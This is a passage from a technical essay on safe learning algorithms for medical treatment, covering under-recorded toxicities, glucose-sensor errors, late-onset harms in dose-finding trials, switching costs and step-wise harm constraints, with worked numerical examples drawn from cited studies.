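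Missing reports also weaken the rules that stop a trial for safety. Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, excludes a dose and all higher doses if the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target, given the data, is above 95%. Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, use the same threshold with a 30% target. With six patients, their rule takes effect only after at least four toxicities. If the true toxicity rate is 60%, at least four of the six patients will have toxicities 54% of the time, but if clinicians record only 70% of toxicities, they will record four or more only 21% of the time.

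### How much harm do clinicians record?

Actual recording rates can be well below 70%. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' toxicity grades with questionnaires from 1,566 women having chemotherapy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, did not exceed 0.37 for any symptom.

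Their counts also show roughly how often clinicians recorded the symptoms patients reported. Midway through the more intensive of two treatment schedules, 253 patients reported pain, and clinicians had recorded it in 108 of them (43%). The rates were 34% for diarrhoea, 65% for nausea and 76% for fatigue. Patients described the past week, whereas clinicians covered the whole previous treatment cycle. Most of these symptoms would also be too mild to count as dose-limiting.

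Clinicians sometimes recorded symptoms that patients did not report. Filis and colleagues write that clinicians' grades were too high in fewer than 5% of cases, but their own table conflicts with this. Of the 705 patients on the standard schedule who were assessed at mid-treatment, 182 (26%) reported no nausea but had it recorded by clinicians.

These errors could affect treatment directly, because an algorithm on the intensive schedule set each dose from the toxicities in earlier cycles. The errors also changed over time. On that schedule, the share of patients for whom clinicians graded pain too low rose by 18 percentage points between the middle and the end of treatment, so a correction estimated early in the trial would have been wrong later.

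When severe toxicities are rare, patients and clinicians can have high overall agreement even if they seldom agree on which cases are severe. *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* (Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,076 symptom ratings from routine care in a French hospital. Patients and clinicians disagreed about whether a symptom was severe in only 1.3% of the ratings. But patients reported just 17 severe symptoms and clinicians 12, and they agreed on only one. For numbness and other nerve damage, each group reported nine severe cases, with no overlap.

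Some of this mismatch comes from timing, because patients filled in questionnaires between chemotherapy sessions and clinicians graded symptoms just before a session. But the study left out symptoms that only the patient or only the clinician had rated, which probably makes agreement look better than it was. Patients' reports are also incomplete, since 29 of the 122 patients never filled in a questionnaire.

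The gap exists partly because clinicians and patients answer different questions. *Including the patient voice in the development and implementation of patient‐reported outcomes* notes that clinicians, unlike patients, have to judge how likely the treatment is to have caused an event. A clinician who attributes fatigue to the cancer may not report it, and the policy then learns that the drug doesn't cause fatigue.

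### Glucose sensors near the danger threshold

Instruments can also be least accurate where accuracy matters most. *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system* (van Baal, Raess and colleagues, 2025) compared a wearable sensor with finger-prick blood tests in 92 hospital patients. It analysed 464 pairs of readings in which blood glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycemia.

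The glucose sensor's average error was 13.9% in people with diabetes who injected insulin under the skin and 50.8% in people undergoing a test in which doctors inject insulin into a vein to bring glucose below 40 mg/dL. A small error is a large percentage of a low glucose value, but a third of the sensor readings during the test were off by more than 20 mg/dL. Across all patients, the average error was 63% when glucose was falling by more than 1 mg/dL per minute and 36% when it was steady or rising slowly.

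The sensor's errors during the insulin test tended to hide low blood glucose. At 15, 45 and 60 minutes after the injection, the sensor read significantly higher than the blood tests. Such sensors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose, but a fixed lag does not seem to explain the errors. When van Baal and colleagues compared each blood test with the sensor reading 15 minutes later, the average error was still 52.1%.

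For a safety limit, missed alarms matter more than average error. In *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, the sensor gave an alarm within 15 minutes for 111 of 169 blood readings below 70 mg/dL (66%), and for 7 of 17 below 54 mg/dL. Just over half of its alarms at 70 mg/dL were correct. *Non-invasive and minimally invasive glucose monitoring devices* cites studies in which two widely used sensors, the Dexcom G6 and the FreeStyle Libre 2, missed about a quarter of readings below 60 mg/dL. A policy that counts alarms as harms would therefore record real harms at a rate close to the 70% in the example, and would also record many false ones.

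Calibration can remove a sensor's average error but not the scatter around it. In *Continuous interstitial glucose monitoring in diabetic and non-diabetic critically ill patients*, sensor and arterial blood glucose readings differed by 10.3 mg/dL on average. The limits of agreement, which usually contain 95% of differences, ran from about −27 to 48 mg/dL. After subtracting the average, a single reading could still be off by 37 mg/dL in either direction.

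A correction for one device may not work for another. *Continuous glucose monitoring using the FreeStyle Libre Pro iQ* reports that mean glucose was 11.6 mg/dL higher in a group wearing the Dexcom G6 than in a similar group wearing the Libre Pro iQ, although some of the difference may be real because the groups consisted of different people. Even on a single device, the displayed value can differ from the logged one, as Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto‐logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3*. If a patient acts on the displayed value and the policy learns from the logged one, the policy links the decision to the wrong reading.

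### When patients enrol faster than harms appear

Phase I cancer trials have traditionally watched for toxicities during the first treatment cycle, often 28 days, but many newer drugs cause harm later. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites data on 576 melanoma patients given the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. The median time to onset ranged from 5.0 weeks for skin toxicities to 15.1 weeks for kidney toxicities.

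A longer follow-up window catches more late harms, but new patients arrive before it closes. In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) give the example of a trial with a 28-day window that enrols one patient a week. When the fifth patient arrives, the outcomes of three earlier patients may still be pending.

If the policy counts pending patients as unharmed, fast enrolment makes a drug look safer than it is. Suppose the true toxicity rate is 40% and toxicities are equally likely in any week of a 12-week follow-up window. With one new patient a week, the first 12 patients have completed 54% of their follow-up on average when the thirteenth arrives, so the apparent rate is about 22%. With two new patients a week, the apparent rate is about 12%, because the first 12 patients have had less follow-up by the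 time the thirteenth arrives.

Cheung and Chappell proposed a widely used solution in 2000, the time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM. It extends the dose-finding method from the leukaemia trial by giving each patient a weight $w_i$, equal to the share of the follow-up window they have completed. If $F(d_i, \beta)$ is the modelled probability of toxicity at patient $i$'s dose over the whole window, the likelihood is

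$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[w_i F(d_i,\beta)\big]^{y_i}\,\big[1 - w_i F(d_i,\beta)\big]^{1-y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has had a toxicity and 0 otherwise. A patient who has had one gets a weight of 1. The rule for choosing the next dose stays the same.

The weight of a patient without a toxicity works like the recording rate in the nine-patient example. Halfway through the window, a toxicity that will eventually happen has only a 50% chance of having appeared. By the same calculation, ruling out a toxicity rate above 30% takes 19 patients without a toxicity at the halfway point, compared with nine who have completed the window.

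This weighting is correct only if toxicities are spread evenly over the window. If they all occur in the second half, a patient at the halfway point provides no information but still gets a weight of one half. Yin and colleagues reviewed 61 trials that used TITE-CRM, with a median window of 12 weeks. At least 33 assumed an even spread, and 35 did not report when toxicities occurred, so readers cannot check the assumption. Only five reported enough detail for others to reproduce the final analysis.

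In a trial of cisplatin for pancreatic cancer that Yin and colleagues reconstructed, the method took about 75 weeks, whereas waiting for every patient's full follow-up would have taken 162. The protocol required two patients to complete nine weeks at a dose before anyone received a higher one, yet the fifth patient got the second dose level when only one patient had completed nine weeks at the first. The recommended dose had an estimated toxicity rate of 20%, but only five patients had taken it. None of them had a toxicity, which by itself is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

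Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs for late toxicities in simulated trials. Each trial enrolled up to 30 patients in groups of three, a new group started every six weeks, and follow-up lasted 18 weeks. When all the doses were unsafe, two designs, including a two-parameter version of TITE-CRM, stopped for safety in about 72% of trials. A design that models each cycle separately stopped in only 29% and recommended the lowest dose in half of the trials. But the two-parameter TITE-CRM also wrongly stopped half of the trials when the lowest dose was the right one.

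In another scenario, the toxicity rate in the first cycle jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth. In simulations with few stopping rules, most designs gave the two doses to similar numbers of patients. These designs aim for a target and set no per-step limit. *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* comes closer to such a limit, because it adds follow-up times to a design that caps the estimated probability of an overdose. *Joint time-to-event partial order continual reassessment method* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to pairs of drugs whose benefit may also appear late.

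Bandit algorithms with delayed feedback usually offer cumulative guarantees. In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) call the unseen losses a "hidden debt" that builds up before results arrive. Their algorithm randomly mixes a baseline policy with a learning one. It gives the learning policy more weight only when the results so far show the baseline falling short by more than a threshold, which includes an allowance for missing results. Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all delays, and the total loss relative to the baseline stays nearly constant.

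For 1,000 patients with a delay of 12 steps each, $\sqrt{T}$ is about 32 and $\sqrt{D}$ about 110, so the delay term dominates. The guarantee also assumes a baseline that gives every available treatment with some minimum probability. Such a baseline would be unacceptable under a per-step limit if any treatment were unsafe.

### Substitute markers

A policy can learn from an earlier sign of harm instead of waiting for the harm that matters. Toxicity in the first treatment cycle is a common substitute for toxicity over the whole course. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* found that over 80% of the articles it reviewed model toxicity as a yes-or-no outcome, which trials often define as a severe event in the first cycle.

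Measuring toxicity only in the first treatment cycle misses much of the harm. Barnett and colleagues cite a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57% of severe toxicities came after the first cycle. First-cycle toxicity can still be useful if designers know how it relates to later toxicity. Barnett and colleagues simulate trials in which the risk for patients with no earlier toxicity falls by two-thirds with each cycle. A first-cycle rate of 30% then corresponds to 39% over three cycles. To keep the three-cycle rate within 30%, designers would have to limit the first-cycle rate to about 22%.

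That conversion can fail for a new drug. If the risk stays at 22% in every cycle because damage builds up, the total over three cycles is about 53%. More first-cycle data would make the 22% estimate more precise but would not reveal the error. That requires full follow-up of patients on the new drug.

Milder early symptoms can serve as a second marker. Lee, Ursino and colleagues (2017), in *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints*, extend TITE-CRM to limit moderate as well as dose-limiting toxicities. In their example, a trial of the cancer drug erlotinib, few patients had dose-limiting toxicities, but many stopped treatment in later cycles because of moderate ones. A policy that measured only dose-limiting toxicities would have classified the drug as easy to tolerate.

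### What the remedies cost

If the error rates are known, the policy can correct for them. Let $s$ be the share of toxicities that clinicians record and $f$ the share of unharmed patients in whom they record one by mistake. A recorded rate $q$ then corresponds to a true rate of

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by $s - f$. With $s = 0.7$, $f = 0.1$ and a true rate of 20%, matching the precision of perfect records takes about three times as many patients.

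Someone first has to measure these rates in a validation sample, for example by interviewing some patients carefully and comparing their answers with the record. Only patients who had a toxicity inform the estimate of $s$. If 20 of 100 interviewed patients had a toxicity and clinicians had recorded 14 of those, the estimate of $s$ is 70%, but the 95% lower bound is 49%. A cautious policy would use the lower figure and require 19 clean reports instead of 13. There would also be two 5% risks of error, one from the validation sample and one from the reports.

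The interviews give accurate data on the treatment those 100 patients took, so the policy doesn't need the correction for them. Validation is useful when the same recording rate applies to later patients and other doses. A constant rate is doubtful if clinicians notice severe reactions more readily than mild ones.

Better recording of harms avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures* describes a randomized trial to test whether clinicians grade toxicities more reliably when they see patients' own reports. Filis and colleagues cite a multinational trial of this kind, published in 2026, in which clinicians came to agree more closely on grades for most symptoms. Closer agreement means less random error, but the grades may all still be too low.

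When the bias is unknown but has a plausible maximum, designers can lower the limit by that maximum. This is safe if the maximum is right, but it slows learning if the actual bias is smaller. Suppose the safety margin is 0.10 and designers allow for a bias of 0.05 when there is none. The margin falls to 0.05, so certification takes four times as many patients. If they allow for 0.10, the policy can never certify the treatment.

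Glucose alarms use the same remedy. The sensor in *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety* warns at 80 mg/dL instead of 70. In people with diabetes, van Baal and colleagues found a bias of 3.3 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 10.7. If the sensor reads too high by that amount on average and its errors are normally distributed, the alarm would have to go off at about 91 mg/dL to catch 95% of cases in which blood glucose is 70. A pump that withheld insulin at that threshold would keep many patients' glucose higher than necessary.

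The simplest remedy for delay is to learn only from patients who have completed the follow-up window. The certified safe set then remains valid for harms within the window, whatever the pattern of onset. New patients can still be enrolled at doses already certified, but each increase has to wait at least one full window. With a 12-week window and one new patient a week, at least 12 patients start treatment at each dose before the first result is complete. Moving from the first of five doses to the last would therefore take at least 48 patients, more than twice as many as the leukaemia trial had.

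## What happens when changing treatment is costly or restricted?

Restrictions on changing treatment slow learning, and some can make the policy break a per-step limit. If a dose must be lowered gradually, the policy cannot stop treatment as soon as the dose becomes unsafe. The algorithms described so far avoid this problem because they are designed for settings where any treatment can be given at any step.

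### Washout, gradual dosing and review

Some treatment changes temporarily leave the patient without effective treatment. According to the US prescribing information for the antidepressant fluoxetine, patients must stop taking it at least five weeks before they start a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant, because the combination can be fatal. Switching back requires a two-week gap. The depression may return during these washout periods. If a policy switches a patient to the other drug and back, the gaps total at least seven weeks.

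Doses of other drugs can only be changed gradually. Adults who take no interacting medicines start the epilepsy drug lamotrigine at 25 mg a day for two weeks, then take 50 mg a day for two more, because a faster increase raises the risk of a severe rash. The US prescribing information also recommends stopping the drug gradually, reducing the dose by about half each week over at least two weeks, unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal.

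People may also limit how often the policy itself changes so that they can review each new version. In the leukaemia trial, the dose could change only between groups of patients, and the investigators could overrule the model. The trial had six groups, so the policy could change at most five times. The Oralytics model was updated weekly, and each version made 14 decisions per participant.

In a trial that treats each patient only once, washout and gradual dosing don't matter. If the tenth patient gets drug A and the eleventh gets drug B, neither patient has changed treatment. However, a limit on policy updates still applies.

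### Why a charge for switching slows learning

Theorists usually subtract a fixed penalty, such as one unit of benefit, for each change of treatment. The best-known results concern adversarial bandits, in which a treatment's benefit may follow any sequence over time instead of varying around a fixed mean. Without the penalty, regret in this setting grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves that with the penalty, no algorithm can do better than order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for $k$ treatments, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and the number of treatments, regret rises from about 32 to 100.

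*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) uses a random walk to explain the difficulty. Suppose a patient's symptom score each day is the previous day's score plus a random change. On treatment B, the score would follow the same path as on A but always be slightly higher, or always slightly lower. While the patient stays on A, the scores contain no information about B, and only the jump in score on the day of a switch does.

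Suppose the two paths differ by $\epsilon$ and the daily changes have a standard deviation of 1. Each switch then gives one noisy measurement of the difference, so identifying the better treatment takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches. A policy that never identifies it can lose about $\epsilon T$. If each switch loses one unit, both losses are about $T^{2/3}$ when $\epsilon = T^{-1/3}$. For 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the policy loses about 100 units whether it makes 100 switches or never identifies the better treatment.

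Clinicians never observe how a patient would have done on the other treatment. If the policy had both outcomes, it could compare the treatments without switching, and regret could stay at order $\sqrt{T}$.

A simple policy achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate by keeping each treatment for a block of about $T^{1/3}$ steps. With 1,000 steps, the blocks last 10 steps, so the policy switches at most 100 times. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that the best possible rate for a fixed number of treatments is slightly lower, at $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$. Gan's algorithm gives more weight to results close to a switch, where the comparison is most informative. It also takes "detours", short trials of another treatment that become more likely after bad results. Under a per-step limit, the algorithm could take a detour only to a treatment already certified as safe.

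For 1,000 steps, Gan's formula gives about 28, which is less than the 32 given by the formula for free switching. Charging for switches cannot make the problem easier, so at this length the constants that both formulas omit must matter more than the rates. The threefold penalty in the earlier comparison therefore does not predict the penalty in a 1,000-step trial. For a million steps, Gan's formula gives about 1,700 and the free-switching formula gives about 1,000.

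### Which case resembles treatment?

Treating a series of new patients resembles a bandit problem with stable random outcomes. Patients' responses to a drug vary around a mean that usually changes little during a trial, so last month's patients on A can be compared with this month's patients on B. The policy can therefore test each treatment in one long block.

One patient with a fluctuating illness is closer to the random walk. If pain gets better and worse over months, a good month on A may reflect the illness and not the drug, and only switching treatments helps separate the two. However, the lower bound is for the hardest difference to detect. If the treatment shifts the score by half the standard deviation of the score's daily changes, about 11 switches are enough to tell the direction of the effect with 95% confidence.

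When outcomes are stable, a policy can learn which treatment is better even under a strict cap on switching. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) studies how the lowest achievable regret depends on such a cap. With two treatments and two permitted switches, a policy can give A to $n$ patients, B to the next $n$, and the better one to everybody else. In a trial of $T$ patients, the test loses up to about $n$ units of benefit, and a difference too small to detect loses about $T/\sqrt{n}$ afterwards. The total loss is lowest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, or 100 patients per treatment in a trial of 1,000. Regret then also grows as $T^{2/3}$, but the policy switches at most twice. With more switches, the policy can stop using a clearly inferior treatment early and keep testing those that are close.

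### SafePE, and the cost of updating rarely

*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) combines rare updates with a cumulative safety requirement. Its algorithm, SafePE (Safe Phased Elimination), meets the same requirement on total benefit as a conservative bandit, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes the benefit of standard care is known.

Before each phase, SafePE calculates what share of patients should get each treatment. It chooses the shares to collect as much data as possible on the least-used new treatment, while ensuring that the mixture meets the requirement even if every new treatment is as bad as the earlier data allow. It then gives each treatment in one block, starting with standard care to build up a surplus. At the end of phase $h$, it drops any new treatment whose estimated benefit is at least $2 \times 2^{-h}$ below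 the best estimate. Standard care remains available, but its share falls to zero once the other treatments are good enough to meet the requirement without it.

With $K$ new treatments, each phase contains at most $K+1$ changes. The minimum phase length doubles from one phase to the next, so there are at most $\log_2(2T)$ phases for $T$ patients, and the number of changes is of order $K\log T$. For three new treatments and 1,000 patients, there are at most ten phases and 40 changes. Reviewers could approve a whole phase at once, so they would need to give at most ten approvals. Zhu and Kveton prove that regret still grows only as $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows as the safety requirement gets stricter.

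In a trial of this size, though, SafePE would not test any new treatments. If total benefit must be at least 90% of that from standard care and $\delta = 0.05$, its formulas require about 1,700 patients to receive standard care before anyone gets a new treatment. In a trial of 10,000, it would give standard care to about 2,200 patients and then each new treatment to about 82 in a row, without using any of their results until the phase ended. SafePE has no per-step limit, so if one of those treatments were dangerous, all 82 patients would be exposed to it.

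Rare updates are less of a problem for a policy that gives only certified treatments. A dose certified today will still be safe next month if the relationship between dose and harm stays the same, so waiting for a review only delays the next increase.

In the earlier dosing example, suppose the policy may change the dose only when the sum of squared doses, which measures its information, has doubled. Under the single-check formula, it raises the dose five times, from 0.3 to 0.36, 0.43, 0.49, 0.55 and 0.59, and reaches 0.59 after about 610 patients. It would reach that dose after about 540 patients if it updated after every patient.

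Updating rarely can even be faster once the policy corrects for checking the data repeatedly. If it divides the 5% risk of error equally among its checks, it needs about 930 patients with five updates and about 1,900 if it updates after every patient. A better correction would narrow this gap, but limiting updates need not slow a cautious policy much. Reviewers should still let the policy withdraw a treatment without approval, in case the certification was wrong or the patients have changed.

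### What the batched lower bound shows

Hu and colleagues, whose Prudent-Banker algorithm handles delayed results, also prove a lower bound for learning in batches, where the policy must choose treatments for a whole block of patients before seeing any of their results. The proof compares two cases that differ only in whether one treatment is slightly worse or slightly better than the others. A policy that frequently uses this treatment falls behind the baseline if the treatment is worse, but one that avoids it misses the benefit if it is better.

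Let $L_1$ be the length of the longest block and $V$ the sum of the squared block lengths. The baseline policy gives each treatment with a probability of at least $p$, and the learning policy may lose at most $\Lambda$ in total compared with it. In the worst case, regret is then at least

$$\frac{3}{256}\sqrt{\frac{V}{p\,L_1}} \;-\; \frac{\sqrt{\Lambda}}{32\sqrt{2}}\; p^{-3/4}\left(\frac{V}{L_1}\right)^{1/4} -\; \Lambda .$$

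This bound measures the loss from staying close to the baseline, not the loss from batching. If all blocks are equally long, $V/L_1$ equals $T$ whatever their length, so the bound is the same for blocks of one patient and blocks of 100. With unequal blocks, $V/L_1$ is smaller than $T$. For 1,000 patients, the bound is very weak. With $p = 0.1$ and $\Lambda = 0$, it guarantees only that the loss is at least about 1.2 units, and with $\Lambda = 1$ it is negative and therefore uninformative.

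Hu and colleagues also state that delays cause any safe algorithm to incur regret of at least order $\sqrt{D/p}$, where $D$ is the sum of all delays. Their formal theorem is weaker because it relies on the batched bound, so it cannot give more than order $\sqrt{T/p}$, even when $D$ is much larger than $T$. Like SafePE, the theorem defines safety by total benefit relative to a baseline, with no per-step limit.

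### Getting back to a safe dose

A limit on how fast the dose may fall conflicts with a per-step limit on expected harm. In the dosing example, expected harm is 0.4 times the dose and may be at most 0.3, so a patient can take 0.75. Suppose the patient's kidneys begin to fail and expected harm rises to equal the dose. The highest safe dose is now 0.3, and an unrestricted policy would give it at the next step. If the dose may drop by at most 25% a week, the first three reductions take it to 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32, and only the fourth can bring it to 0.3, so for three weeks the patient receives a dose already known to be too high.

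The safety proofs for LC-LUCB do not cover this situation, because Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the baseline treatment is available at every step. The patient on 0.75 would need four weeks to reach the safe dose.

A dose is therefore certifiable only if the way back from it is also safe. Before giving it, the policy has to check that a permitted sequence of reductions leads to a safe dose and that expected harm stays within the limit at each one, even if the patient's condition gets worse on the way. How high the dose can go depends on how quickly the patient's sensitivity can rise:

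| Fastest rise in harm per unit of dose | Highest dose with a safe way back |
|---|---|
| By a third each week | 0.75 |
| Doubling within a week | 0.50 |
| From 0.4 to 1 within a week | 0.40 |

The table assumes that harm per unit never exceeds 1 and that clinicians measure any change before choosing the next dose. In the first row, a 25% reduction exactly offsets the rise, because $\tfrac{4}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1$. In the last row, the patient has to stay at 0.4 from the start so that a single 25% cut reaches 0.3. If harm appears late, the reductions also start late, so the highest permissible dose is even lower.

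Reducing the dose can also cause harm, such as withdrawal symptoms or seizures. Harm then depends on both the previous dose and the new one, and a policy can reach a point where every option exceeds the harm limit. Suppose staying on a dose has an expected harm of 0.5, stopping abruptly 0.4, and tapering 0.35 in the first week. If the limit is 0.3, the policy should never have given that dose, even if it looked safe at the time. The advice on lamotrigine allows faster withdrawal when safety requires it. A policy could have a similar exception, but someone would need to know how much harm stopping suddenly causes.

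Frequent updates also hurt performance more when treatment has to change gradually. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) reports a simulation in which each action divides a fixed total among eight options, and a cap limits how much that division can change within a window of eight steps. Two algorithms never violated the cap. The one that rarely changed its target had substantially lower regret because it spent far fewer steps moving between targets. A standard algorithm without the restriction violated the cap whenever it jumped too far. A policy can check this kind of cap in advance because the cap applies to the policy's own choices, but it can't check harm in advance because harm has to be learned from patients.

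### How long to stay on a treatment before switching

Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, study changes that are dangerous because they come too quickly. They use a patient with several available therapies as their motivating example. A physician names the next therapy, and the algorithm decides the dose of the current one and when to switch. Each therapy changes the patient's state according to

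$$x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + B_i u_t + \omega_{t+1},$$

where $x_t$ lists the patient's deviations from normal, $u_t$ is the dose and $\omega_{t+1}$ is noise. The matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ describe therapy $i$ and are unknown.

Rapid switching can destabilize a patient even if each therapy works well alone. Suppose a patient has two measurements, each 1 unit above normal. Therapy 1 halves both deviations at every step but also adds twice the second deviation to the first. Therapy 2 also halves both, but adds twice the first deviation to the second. On therapy 1 alone, the first deviation rises to 2.5, then falls to 1.1 after four steps and 0.13 after eight. If the patient alternates between the therapies at every step, the second deviation is almost 24 after four steps and keeps growing.

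Chekan and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimum time on each therapy. Their safety condition is that the expected squared size of the patient's deviations at each switch be at most a fraction $q$ of its size at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. It is enough to stay on the current therapy for

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \rho + \ln \rho' + \ln(1/q)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}$$

steps. Here $\eta$ is the guaranteed share by which a weighted measure of the deviations shrinks at each step, apart from noise. The numbers $\rho$ and $\rho'$, for the current and the next therapy, are larger when some deviations are much costlier to correct than others. With $\rho = \rho' = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the patient has to stay for ten steps. If the data guarantee only $\eta = 0.1$, the minimum is 20 steps. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate of $\eta$, so uncertainty about a therapy makes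 the patient stay on it longer.

Until the algorithm has enough data on a therapy, it uses a dosing rule already known to stabilize the patient. It keeps the rule fixed between switches and adds small random variations to the dose to learn. With $n$ switches, regret grows as $n^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term proportional to the number of switches to therapies under which deviations are penalized more heavily.

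This guarantee is much weaker than a per-step harm limit. It covers only the patient's expected state at the moments of switching, so it allows the temporary rise from 1 to 2.5 in the example. It also requires a safe dosing rule and a fairly accurate initial model for every therapy, which investigators don't have for a new drug. The minimum stay could also harm a patient who reacts badly to a therapy and may need to stop it at once.

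### Could one theorem cover both harm and switching?

The closest result comes from communication networks. *Bi-Level Online Provisioning and Scheduling with Switching Costs and Cross-Level Constraints* (Liu, Koksal and Shi, 2026) considers an operator who sets a bandwidth budget for each episode and incurs a switching cost for changing it. Within each episode, a learning algorithm decides how to use the bandwidth. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, expected use stays within the budget in every episode. The regret bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes and is inversely proportional to the safety margin of a known baseline.

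Switching adds almost nothing to the regret of Liu and colleagues' algorithm because the penalty is proportional to the square of the change. The algorithm's adjustments shrink to order $1/k$ in episode $k$, and the sum of $1/k^2$ is finite. If every change carried a penalty of one unit, however small the change, the same adjustments would add about one unit per episode. A squared penalty may suit small dose adjustments but not a washout, which either takes five weeks or isn't needed.

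The result also doesn't transfer directly to patients, because the penalty applies to changes in the budget and not to changes in the algorithm's actions within an episode. The limit covers expected use over the whole episode, so use in a single step can still be high.

There may be no published theorem guaranteeing that a policy stays within a harm limit at every step when each change of treatment carries a penalty. Such a theorem would need stronger assumptions than LC-LUCB does. A safe baseline would have to be reachable through safe steps from every treatment the policy gives. The policy would need an upper bound on the harm of each change, including harm from withdrawal and time without treatment, before making that change for the first time. It would also need information on how fast a patient's condition can worsen compared with how fast the dose can fall.

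The achievable regret would depend on how outcomes change over time. If they vary around fixed means, a policy that updates rarely and chooses only treatments with a certified way to switch back might keep regret close to order $\sqrt{T}$. If they can drift like the random walk, regret must grow at least as fast as $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$. A harm limit does not lower this bound, because the limit rules nothing out when every treatment is already known to be safe. Regret would also have to be measured against a policy that faces the same restrictions, since otherwise it would include losses from not making changes that no clinician could make.

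## What changes when one treatment decision affects the patient's next state?

When a treatment affects the patient's next state, a policy can choose one that meets the harm limit at the current step but makes the limit impossible to meet later. This problem arises with doses that can only be lowered gradually, drugs that keep acting after the patient has taken them, and damage that does not heal.

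### A harmless dose that leads to an unsafe state

Suppose a patient's glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 10 mg/dL in each of the next four hours. Nothing else changes it. At a glucose of 180, an insulin pump gives 3 units, so the next four hourly readings are 150, 120, 90 and 60. The first three are within the limit, but once the pump has given the dose, it cannot prevent the fourth, because it can only give or withhold insulin, and neither raises glucose. The largest dose that is safe over all four hours is 2.75 units. A policy that checked only the next reading would allow 11 units.

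The patient state also needs to include how much insulin is still active. A glucose of 90 mg/dL is harmless in a patient with no active insulin, but not in one whose last dose will lower it by another 30 mg/dL. With only the glucose reading, the policy cannot distinguish between these two patients.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give a procedure for finding such states, which they call potentially unsafe. Let $U$ be the set of states that are unsafe in themselves, and let $\Delta_h(s,a)$ contain every state that might follow if a patient in state $s$ gets treatment $a$ at step $h$. Starting from the last step, where $U_H = U$, they work backwards:

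$$U_h = U_{h+1} \cup \{\, s : \Delta_h(s,a) \cap U_{h+1} \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every treatment } a \,\}.$$

A state joins the set of potentially unsafe states if every available treatment might lead into that set at the next step. In the insulin example, the set includes a glucose of 90 with a further fall of 30 to come, 120 with a fall of 60 to come, and 150 with a fall of 90 to come. The policy must therefore not give 3 units at 180. None of these states is potentially unsafe if the patient can be relied on to eat sugar when the pump sounds an alarm, but that may not work at night.

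The definition counts every possible next state, however unlikely. An intensive care patient could deteriorate under any treatment, so nearly every state would be potentially unsafe and no policy would qualify. Designers could ignore transitions below some small probability, but small risks add up over a course of treatment. A risk of 0.1% per hour amounts to about 9% over 96 hours.

### Three kinds of constraint

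The most common constraint on a Markov decision process limits the expected total harm of an episode, which here is one patient's course of $H$ decisions:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \mu .$$

The per-step limit, $c(s_h,a_h) \le \tau$, now has to hold at every state a patient visits, for the treatment they get there. Other methods allow some violations but keep their sum over $K$ patients small, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones:

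$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{\, c(s_h^k,a_h^k) - \tau,\ 0 \,\}.$$

The three can give different results for the same patient. Suppose there are five decisions, with a limit of 0.3 per step and 1.5 in total.

| Expected harm at the five decisions | Total | Steps above 0.3 | Added to the violation sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 at each | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
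| 0.32 at each | 1.6 | 5 | 0.1 |

The patient in the top row meets the limit on the total despite one very dangerous decision. The patient in the bottom row breaks both limits but adds little to the violation sum. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) give a more extreme example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, in which harm alternates between 1 above and 1 below the limit over 100 episodes. If episodes below the limit can offset those above it, the violation sum is zero, even though half of the episodes broke the limit.

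Only the per-step limit provides a guarantee for each decision, but it does not protect patients from potentially unsafe states unless the policy looks ahead or the designers can assume no such states exist.

### Staying within the limit with a known safe treatment

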